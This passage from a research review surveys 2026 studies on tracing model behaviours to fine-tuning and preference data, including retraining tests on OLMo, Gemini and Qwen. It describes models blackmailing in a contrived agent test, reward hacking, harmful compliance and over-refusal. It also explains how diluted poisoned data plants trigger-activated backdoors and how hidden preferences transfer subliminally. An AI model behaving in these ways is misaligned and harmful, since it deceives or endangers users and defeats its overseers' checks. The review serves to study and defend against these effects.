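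Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr also tried to clean the fine-tuning set with the method. They fine-tuned one model on all 200 pairs, one without the pairs that an automatic criterion flagged, and one without the flagged pairs that a human reviewer also considered misdirected. A language model then judged the three models' responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning set | Correct decisions (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
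|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 74 |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5 | 97 |
| Without automatically flagged pairs | 80.0 | 96 |
| Without pairs a reviewer rejected | 84.0 | 96 |

The automatic criterion improved the result by one prompt in 200, and human review improved it by nine. The experiment is weak evidence that the flagged pairs were responsible, because it used one seed, had no comparison with random removals, and changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers.

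The landlord pair's response begins with "I can't", so this method could measure the pair's effect on refusal directly. But the 75 features come from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. If none of them represents legal matters, no coefficient in the rule could reveal a new link between legal questions and refusal, and the developer would have to choose a different set of features.

### From a test item to a concept

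Ordinary influence functions often pick out examples that merely share words with the test item. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test item's loss with the strength of a concept. They take a direction $v$, such as a linear probe or a persona vector for "evil", and measure the projection of the activations $a(x')$ on a test input $x'$. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means more of the concept, the influence is

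$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(x')\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z)$$

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by SAE feature to see what each method had found. The top groups for ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the "evil" direction as the target, the top groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

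They tested the rankings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. The concept-based scores worked best on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code set gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

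These scores need gradients for every training example, and scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds even without counting the work of estimating the curvature. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper methods by simplifying the formula. If the inverse Hessian is replaced by the identity matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J(x')\,J(z)^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights. The product $J(x')J(z)^\top$ is the kernel from the one-step formula, computed for activations instead of logits. If we also replace the kernel with the identity matrix, we get $-v^\top \nabla_a \ell(z)$, which does not depend on the test input. It measures whether training pushes the activations on the example towards the concept.

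One can approximate this last quantity without gradients by comparing the training response $y$ with the response $\hat y$ that the model would have written itself:

$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, \hat y)\big]$$

This is the projection difference, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced to screen data with persona vectors. It gives a high score to an example whose response is more evil or sycophantic than the model's own. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's responses. The vector filter, which omits the second term, took 57 seconds, but it can flag examples that would teach the model nothing because the model already responds that way. Both methods need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

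Both methods did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour under test. On medical advice and misaligned opinions, they beat ordinary influence functions at finding the examples behind the evil answers. On mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. The missing kernel may explain why. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations are mostly unrelated to the "evil" direction, and any effect on other answers must come through weights the two tasks share.

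The vector filter did best in a test on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale, so the test provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour.

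### How preference training made OLMo 2 comply

Persona vectors require the developer to name a trait in advance. Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire instead built a direction from a change in behaviour they had already noticed. The developers of OLMo 2 7B released versions from before and after preference training with DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO-trained version complied 95 per cent of the time. Other formatting instructions had similar effects, and the problem was worse in the 32-billion-parameter version.

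Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests on which the two versions differed in this way. They ran both versions' responses through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe vector $v$. A preference pair has a difference of its own, between its chosen response $y^+$ and its rejected response $y^-$, so they ranked all the pairs by

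$$s = \cos\big(v,\; a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-)\big)$$

A pair scores high if the change from its other response to its preferred one resembles the change from refusing to complying. When the researchers added $v$ to the earlier model's activations, the model began to comply with harmful requests, but only if they included a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captured this specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

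In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a crude or explicit request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Nobody had set out to reward compliance with these requests. Twenty language models wrote the responses, GPT-4o graded them against a rubric, and the highest-graded response became the chosen one.

To find out whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri edited the set of 378,000 pairs, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on 120 harmful prompts from real users.

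| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63 |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78 |
| Remove all pairs with responses from the four worst models | 84 |

The best of four models came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the closest of the 150 differences instead of their mean. Removing pairs or swapping their responses made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping also slightly lowered mathematics scores.

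Retraining without the pairs removed most of the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone. But the 30,000 pairs are 8 per cent of the dataset, and the experiment doesn't show what any one of them did. With the smallest removals, a gradient-based method and a language model acting as judge both beat the probe. The probe may be better at finding the whole group of relevant pairs than at identifying the few worst ones. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge.

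### Forecasting what a preference set will teach

The probe could trace OLMo 2's odd behaviour only after someone had noticed it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Goodfire, try to predict such changes from the data before training. They study Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that OLMo 3's developers used.

They ran both responses from each pair through Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO, and recorded which SAE features were active. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and separately grouped pairs whose responses deal with similar things, regardless of which response was the chosen one. For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, a score $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more often in the chosen response. If a bar denotes an average over pairs, the forecast for a data group $B_k$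 is

$$\bar u_m(\text{inside } B_k) - \bar u_m(\text{outside } B_k)$$

Subtracting the average over the rest of the data removes general differences, such as chosen responses tending to be longer. A large positive value predicts that DPO will strengthen those features on that subject.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's responses before and after DPO training. The forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different feature groups changed. A second version, which forecasts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of its groups made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so neither figure measures how well the forecasts would hold for unfamiliar prompts.

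The method found behaviours that few people would think to test for. DPO made the model invent web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. It also made the model readily write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. More seriously, some chosen responses complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model became more likely to do the same.

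To test the method on a known behaviour, the researchers altered the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to benchmark questions. Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the method found the planted behaviour and that changing the training removed it.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of preventing a predicted change. The most consistent for safety was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score $s_u$ from the reward $r$ during training:

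$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s_u(x, y)$$

This generally made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Filtering can only remove a lesson from the data, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can push the model further in the opposite direction.

The narrower behaviours were harder to prevent. On average, the best intervention reduced all four that Bhalla and colleagues tried, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They attribute this to their assumption that a reward is a sum of independent concepts. Flattery about physics overlaps with flattery in general, and unpleasant fan fiction overlaps with other fiction, so the model can learn the behaviour from data that the intervention does not affect.

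Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It is building the techniques into Silico, a platform for people who train models, and invites readers of its announcement to sign up. In the announcement, Goodfire reports the $R^2$ of 0.9 but not the 0.58, although it says that the fixes for invented links and physics flattery were only partly successful. Ai2, the research institute that develops OLMo and Dolci, published its own account in September 2026. Ai2 is more cautious about safety, saying that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to individual preference pairs. It also says that its release of the data and intermediate models made the work possible, which is an argument for its own approach. Ai2's account mainly relays Goodfire's experiments, so it adds little independent evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

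### What the methods assume about features

Each method depends on some earlier claim about the inside of the model, and an error there carries over to the scores.

| Target of the score | What the method assumes |
|---|---|
| One component | The component does the job that the probe measures, and indirect effects can be ignored |
| A rule over SAE features | A weighted sum of the chosen features predicts the behaviour |
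| A concept direction, with gradients | Moving along the direction produces the behaviour |
| A concept direction, by projection | As above, and data that express the concept also teach it |
| A direction from an observed change | As above, and one average difference represents the change |
| Groups of SAE features | The features cover what the model will learn, and the groups are independent |

Screening data before fine-tuning also requires the direction to exist in the model by then. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that many directions do. The researchers prompted successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to continue text about a character with a given trait, such as evil, and then text about a character without it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in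 the two cases. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the final assistant's activations still changed its behaviour.

However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Vectors this far apart can produce the same trait, as can steering vectors trained with different seeds, but they might rank the same training examples quite differently. A vector that steers successfully may therefore still be unsuitable for screening data.

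Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily move a model along its persona vectors either. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured the average shift in activations on neutral prompts. About half of each shift's length lay along one axis that all the models shared. After this axis was removed, traits with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more likely to have opposite directions than random pairs of traits. A developer who measures the landlord pair's effect along a "refusal" direction should therefore compare it with the effect of an unrelated pair, because some of the movement may occur with any fine-tuning.

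The examples that look worst also may not do the most harm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for EK-FAC influence scores. Yet removing data by influence score changed the model's misalignment at least as much as removing it by WildGuard score. The influence scores also worked best for the model that had produced them, so an example's harm depends partly on the model. A projection uses the model's own activations, but like the classifier it mainly measures what the example contains.

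Another problem is that SAE features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that their interpretability can vary between runs, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders that work equally well do not necessarily find the same features. An autoencoder can also split one concept into several features. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, SAE features had fewer side effects on other formatting than linear probes did, but they also removed less of the formatting overall, perhaps because separate features represent bold text in different contexts. The landlord pair might appear to strengthen a feature for legal advice in one autoencoder and a feature for polite refusals in another. Repeating the analysis with a second autoencoder would show whether the explanation depends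 on which autoencoder is used.

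## Retraining tests: removing, replacing and rewriting examples

Goodfire tested its ranking of OLMo 2's preference pairs by removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining the model, which eliminated most of the harmful behaviour. In 2026, several groups ran similar tests on supervised fine-tuning data. Some removed the examples they blamed for a behaviour, while others kept the prompts and changed the responses. Removing the blamed examples often had no more effect than removing the same number at random.

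### Seven habits of OLMo 3

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to find the examples that give OLMo 3 7B its habits as an assistant. They started from the model after pretraining and mid-training but before supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training had added 100 billion tokens that concentrate on maths, code, instruction following and reasoning. To keep each run short, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the developers' fine-tuning data.

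They picked seven habits that set the fine-tuned model apart from the starting model. The fine-tuned model used bold text and other formatting, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal, favoured the Chinese government's positions, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused risky requests while redirecting the user. They tested each habit with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

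For every habit, Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples with several methods. EK-FAC estimated each example's influence. A Gemini 3 Flash judge read each example and scored how far it might encourage the habit. A probe compared each example's activations with a direction that separates responses with the habit from responses without it. Activation-based methods checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same way as on questions that bring out the habit. Rosser and Lee then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of each ranking, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

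Refusal was the only habit that targeted removal clearly reduced. For the others, removing the top 10 per cent was no better than removing a random 10 per cent, and most of the behaviour survived even the larger cut. Talk of ethical frameworks disappeared in one run that used the probe, but that run had barely produced an assistant, and the model scored like the starting model on every other habit too. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed examples in stages, and the habit declined just as fast when they chose the examples at random.

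After removal of the top-ranked 10 per cent of examples (2,500), the retrained model validated users' feelings as much as before. The phrase "your feelings are valid" should have been easy to remove, because only about 50 examples (0.2 per cent) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The rankings could have missed some of these, but only about 300 examples contain the word "feeling" at all, so it would be surprising if every method had missed most of the relevant ones.

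Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the code for bold, from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many responses as before. Ranking errors cannot explain this result, because deleting every double asterisk requires no ranking.

To check that the methods worked at all, the researchers mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

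| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72 |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00 |

The probe and the judge can find bad data when half the dataset is bad, but this is an easy test. All the bad examples are about finance, so a judge could succeed largely by recognising the subject. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either some of the advice does much more harm than the rest, or the runs differed for reasons unrelated to the data.

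### Habits that come with being an assistant

Rosser and Lee also trained the starting model on coding problems alone. The habits still appeared, although bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal was the only one that did not increase. When they added back the examples that the judge or probe had ranked in the top quarter for refusal, the model began to refuse again.

Coding problems contain few upset users and few political questions, so it is unclear what they could have taught the model about either. Every response may carry a faint trace of all the assistant's habits. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that the model had already learned what an assistant sounds like during mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses brings out the whole character. The mid-training data included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that OLMo's developers later reused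 for fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee tested this idea by taking responses from OLMo's fully fine-tuned model, cutting them off just before a habit appeared, and asking the starting model to continue. For most habits, it continued in much the same way, so it already had them. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which they conclude fine-tuning did teach. But filtering removed only one of the two, so knowing that fine-tuning taught a behaviour is not enough to predict whether filtering will remove it.

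When they repeated the experiment on a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings. This fits their explanation, although that model needed four times as much training before it behaved like an assistant.

The small training set may also have hidden some effects. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the version that OLMo's developers released. A model that fails to act as an assistant tends to score low on all the habits, so some of the differences between runs probably reflect how well each run taught the model to act as an assistant.

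### Swapping Gemini's responses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar problem with its own models. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from Google DeepMind, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Yet filtering the fine-tuning data often fails to remove unwanted traits, even though this finding suggests it should. Engels and Nanda, who also supervised Rosser and Lee's project, investigated why in the company's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026).

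The study covered three traits. In date confusion, Gemini doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The blackmail test uses a deliberately contrived scenario in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. In the test for negative emotion, the user repeatedly tells Gemini that it is wrong, and another model rates the intensity of the emotion in Gemini's replies from 0 to 10.

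Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why such traits survive filtering. Four of them blame the responses in the training data:

- Mild versions of the trait slip past the filter and generalise to stronger ones.
- The responses transmit the trait through subliminal learning.
- The responses identify the assistant as Gemini, and the model fills in the rest from what it read about Gemini in pretraining.
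- The model infers from all the responses together what kind of assistant would write them, and that kind of assistant has the trait.

Two explanations involve the prompts. The prompts may not specify the right behaviour in the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining, or some prompts may lead to strange generalisation no matter how good the responses are. The last explanation is that pretraining has already fixed the trait and no fine-tuning data will remove it.

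To choose between these, they took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different responses to the same prompts. One set contained OLMo's original training responses, which came from two other open models. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses and largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's. The prompts and base model were the same in both cases, so the responses must have made the difference. Teachers with more of a trait tended to produce students with more of it. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because teacher and student started from different weights.

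Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Engels and Nanda switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. They have not determined whether Gemini's prompts or its responses to them are the cause. Because the three traits behaved so differently, the researchers doubt that fine-tuning transmits a single quality of "being Gemini" that produces all three.

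They then looked for the prompts that mattered most. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. They varied what the student learned on these prompts and on all the others:

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Present |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Present |
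| Dropped | OLMo's responses | Absent |

Replacing the responses to 7 per cent of the prompts removed the trait, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when the responses replaced or dropped were those to 540 prompts on which one of the models role-played. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails in the test because it is inclined to role-play, and that the student inherits this inclination.

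Engels and Nanda describe the date prompts as both sufficient and necessary for date confusion. The first row of the table shows that they are sufficient. But the confusion remains when they are removed, so they are necessary only in the weaker sense that it disappears when training uses those same prompts to teach something else. Without the date prompts, some property of Gemini's other responses produces the confusion, but Engels and Nanda do not know which property.

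Blackmail was also easier to change than date confusion. Almost every substitution affected it, including one that used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. Differences in ability could partly explain this, because the models trained on OLMo's responses noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often. But when they did notice it, they were also the least likely to use it.

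### Why a replacement does more than a deletion

The formula for a single training step suggests a reason for the difference. Consider a one-token response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Compared with a step on the original pair, leaving the pair out changes the log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by

$$\eta\, A(x')\,K(x',x)\,\big(p(x) - e_y\big)$$

whereas replacing $y$ with another response $y'$ changes them by

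$$\eta\, A(x')\,K(x',x)\,\big(e_{y'} - e_y\big)$$

The model's own probabilities $p(x)$ cancel in the second expression. If the model already gives $y$ a probability of 0.99, the entry for $y$ has a size of 0.01 after a deletion and 1 after a replacement. Deleting an example that the model already predicts therefore has almost no effect, but replacing it pushes the model strongly away from that response. A student that has learned Gemini's manner from 9,266 other responses may be in roughly this position when it reaches a date prompt. The advantage of replacement would shrink over many steps as the model learned the new response.

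Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to say that it cannot answer, in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of abstaining on 300 questions, many of them with no known answer or a false premise. In one of the examples it ranked as most helpful, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant explains that it cannot provide one for a fictional character.

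The researchers took 2.5 per cent of the data from each end of the ranking. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses, either to abstain or to answer the question. They always retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order.

Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or doubling examples, but these effects were small and erratic, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Giving the examples other weights worked no better. Rewriting the same examples raised or lowered abstention as intended in all four models, and usually had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the supposedly helpful examples, the effect often appeared early in training and then faded. When they rewrote the supposedly harmful ones, the effect tended to build up during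 training, except in Gemma 3 4B.

They also selected examples by projecting each example's activations onto a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to give an answer worked about as well as rewriting the influential examples. Rewriting them to abstain had little effect, probably because many already abstained. The formula for a replacement would predict this, since $e_{y'} - e_y$ is zero when the new response matches the old one.

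A second experiment applied the same procedure to safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows two of the benchmarks, on which a higher score means safer responses. The influential examples are those whose original responses should encourage refusal, according to their influence scores.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
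|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Teaching the model to comply damaged its safety badly, but on WildJailbreak the damage was almost as great when Luo and colleagues chose the examples at random, so the attribution method contributed little to that result. The method made more difference on HarmBench, and on WildJailbreak when they taught the model to refuse.

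Rewriting the influential examples to refuse lowered the score on XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal, but the score fell to the same 0.252 when they rewrote the examples to comply, and excessive refusal can hardly explain that. On a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, the score rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after rewriting to refuse.

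Even a successful rewrite is weak evidence that the original responses caused the behaviour, because a new response has a different gradient. Luo and colleagues make this distinction and use the scores only to decide which prompts to change.

### When the examples look harmless

A developer can rewrite a response only after deciding something is wrong with it, but responses that pass on a trait may show nothing to correct. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained student models on the responses of a model that favours gambles and sometimes rationalises breaking a rule against them. Students from three model families became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so a filter for broken rules would have found none.

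In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy reproduced the inheritance of traits without access to a company's fine-tuning data. According to the summary of that work by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed between models, and removing examples that obviously displayed a trait did not always stop it from passing.

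Students do not always inherit their teacher's traits, though. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher for financial reasoning. The teacher was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions, but its students were no more censored than the original base model. Their company, CTGT, has an interest in this result because it promotes its own finance models in the same article. The result is still plausible, because finance questions rarely trigger political censorship. Similarly, date confusion in Gemini's students depended most on prompts that involved dates.

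Researchers seldom know which examples in real fine-tuning data caused a behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the right ones. Rosser and colleagues therefore used Phantom Transfer, an artificial dataset that extends subliminal learning from number sequences to ordinary instructions. A teacher model with a hidden preference for a person, country or institution answers everyday prompts, and a filter removes explicit references to the preferred subject. A student model trained on the remaining responses still acquires the preference. A teacher without the preference also answers the prompts, so the researchers know what an unpoisoned response looks like.

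They report that GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can identify the planted trait without a prior description of it. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an article that a language model wrote and that may contain errors, gives some details. The planted favourites were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. GradDiff labelled the distinguishing features of the poisoned data as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which were close enough for a person to guess each favourite. Another method, based on activations, gave less informative labels.

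According to Barlark, swapping poisoned responses for their clean counterparts generally removed more of the preference than dropping them did, which agrees with the Gemini experiments. Swapping also helped when the researchers picked the responses at random, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data. The most effective methods for choosing which documents to change were a language-model judge and MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. SwapMagic, a new variant designed for swaps, did better than MAGIC and could also plant a preference in clean data.

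Barlark also reports the researchers' warning that Phantom Transfer is an unusually favourable test and that their early attempts in more realistic settings failed. A company whose model has an unwanted trait would not already have a clean version of each training response. It would have to get new responses from people or from another model, and that model might introduce traits of its own.

### Some bad advice is worse than other bad advice

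Influence scores can be useful when all the training data looks equally bad. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45 per cent of the model's answers to 44 unrelated or loosely related questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, repeating every experiment with 12 seeds.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
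|---|---|
| None | about 45 |
| Random | about 45 |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40 |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55 |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | about 45 |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47 |

WildGuard had separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, but here all the examples it ranked were bad advice, and its ranking was much less useful than the influence scores.

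The scores also predicted misalignment across the whole range. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. When they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1 per cent (59 examples) produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset produced, while the bottom 1 per cent produced hardly any.

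Nobody can yet say what the influential examples have in common. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the user's vulnerability. More influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. An example's length and training loss were also poor predictors of its influence.

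An example's influence may depend partly on the model. Influence scores from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model could still guide filtering, though less well.

Some examples may also have little influence because the model learns little from them. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice just under 80 per cent of the time, down from about 95 per cent. So the scores reflect both how strongly an example teaches bad career advice and how well that lesson spreads to other subjects.

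### When removing examples is enough

Even with the best ranking, removing a fifth of the career advice lowered misalignment by only five points. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it, so the remaining four-fifths was far more than enough to teach the behaviour. Removal can work well when it eliminates nearly all the examples that teach a behaviour, as the judge did with the risky financial advice.

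For the same reason, it matters how many kinds of examples teach a behaviour. OLMo 3 did not learn to refuse from coding problems, so the examples that taught refusal must have been concentrated elsewhere in the data, and a judge or probe could find enough of them to make a difference. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides appeared after training on almost any data, so ranking examples cannot isolate their cause, which is spread over the whole dataset.

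A developer could check for this before computing any scores. If the assistant with the landlord pair still declines the employment question after training on only the coding examples in its dataset, deleting the 41 refusals of legal questions would probably achieve little. If it answers the question, the refusals are much more likely to be the cause, and a run without them would be worth the compute.

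Rewriting the 41 responses as useful legal information might work in either case, because it would teach the assistant how to answer such questions instead of leaving it to generalise from the other pairs. Luo and colleagues note that their approach suits behaviours like refusal, where the opposite response is clear. It is much less clear how to rewrite a correct solution to a coding problem so that it stops making a model lean liberal.

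Each of these experiments changed at least dozens of examples at once. If removing 2,500 carefully chosen examples leaves a habit intact, deleting one of them is very unlikely to remove it. But these tests cannot show whether the landlord pair raises refusals by three percentage points or not at all, because seed noise would hide a difference that small.

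## When an example's effect depends on the rest of the data

The landlord pair has little effect because the data includes forty similar refusals, and it might have a large effect without them. Its effect therefore depends partly on the rest of the data. Most attribution methods nevertheless give each example one score and add the scores to predict the effect of a group. This works badly when examples have an effect only in combination or when many examples teach the same thing.

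### Poison that works only when diluted

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of examples whose effect depends on the rest of the data. The researchers fine-tuned small models on "poisoned" examples linked to an unwanted trait, and the models barely learned it. When the researchers mixed in "clean" examples of the same kind but without the trait, the models learned the trait as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The paper's title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

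The main experiment builds on subliminal learning. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The researchers kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. The same model without the instructions continued lists for users with other names or no name. A student model trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists answered everyday questions in English, even when Michael asked them. A student trained on those lists plus 100,000 from the model without the instructions usually answered Michael in German and everyone else in English.

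In a second experiment, which used no teacher model, students learned to answer "Michael: Tell me one kind of bird" with one of 208 outdated names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked the question, and the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use. The researchers then asked the students about topics such as immigration and money, and a language model judged whether the answers sounded like they came from the 19th century.

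The third experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded. In one poisoned example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says the grade depends on the proportion of technical keywords, so the assistant just lists keywords. Each poisoned example begins with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour so that the model will associate the behaviour with that prompt and not adopt it generally. The clean examples are the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

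The table shows how often Qwen3-8B displayed each trait.

| Trait and trigger | Poison only, with trigger (%) | Mixture, with trigger (%) | Mixture, without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, "Michael" | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| 19th-century persona, "Michael" | 8.1 | 71.9 | at most 6.1 |
| Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |

In the first two rows, the researchers added clean data to a fixed amount of poison. In the third, they kept the total at 970 examples, so the mixture contained only a fifth as much poison (194 examples), but it produced more than twice as much misalignment. One of the student's answers, to someone whose niece might have swallowed a button battery, was that such batteries are safe to swallow.

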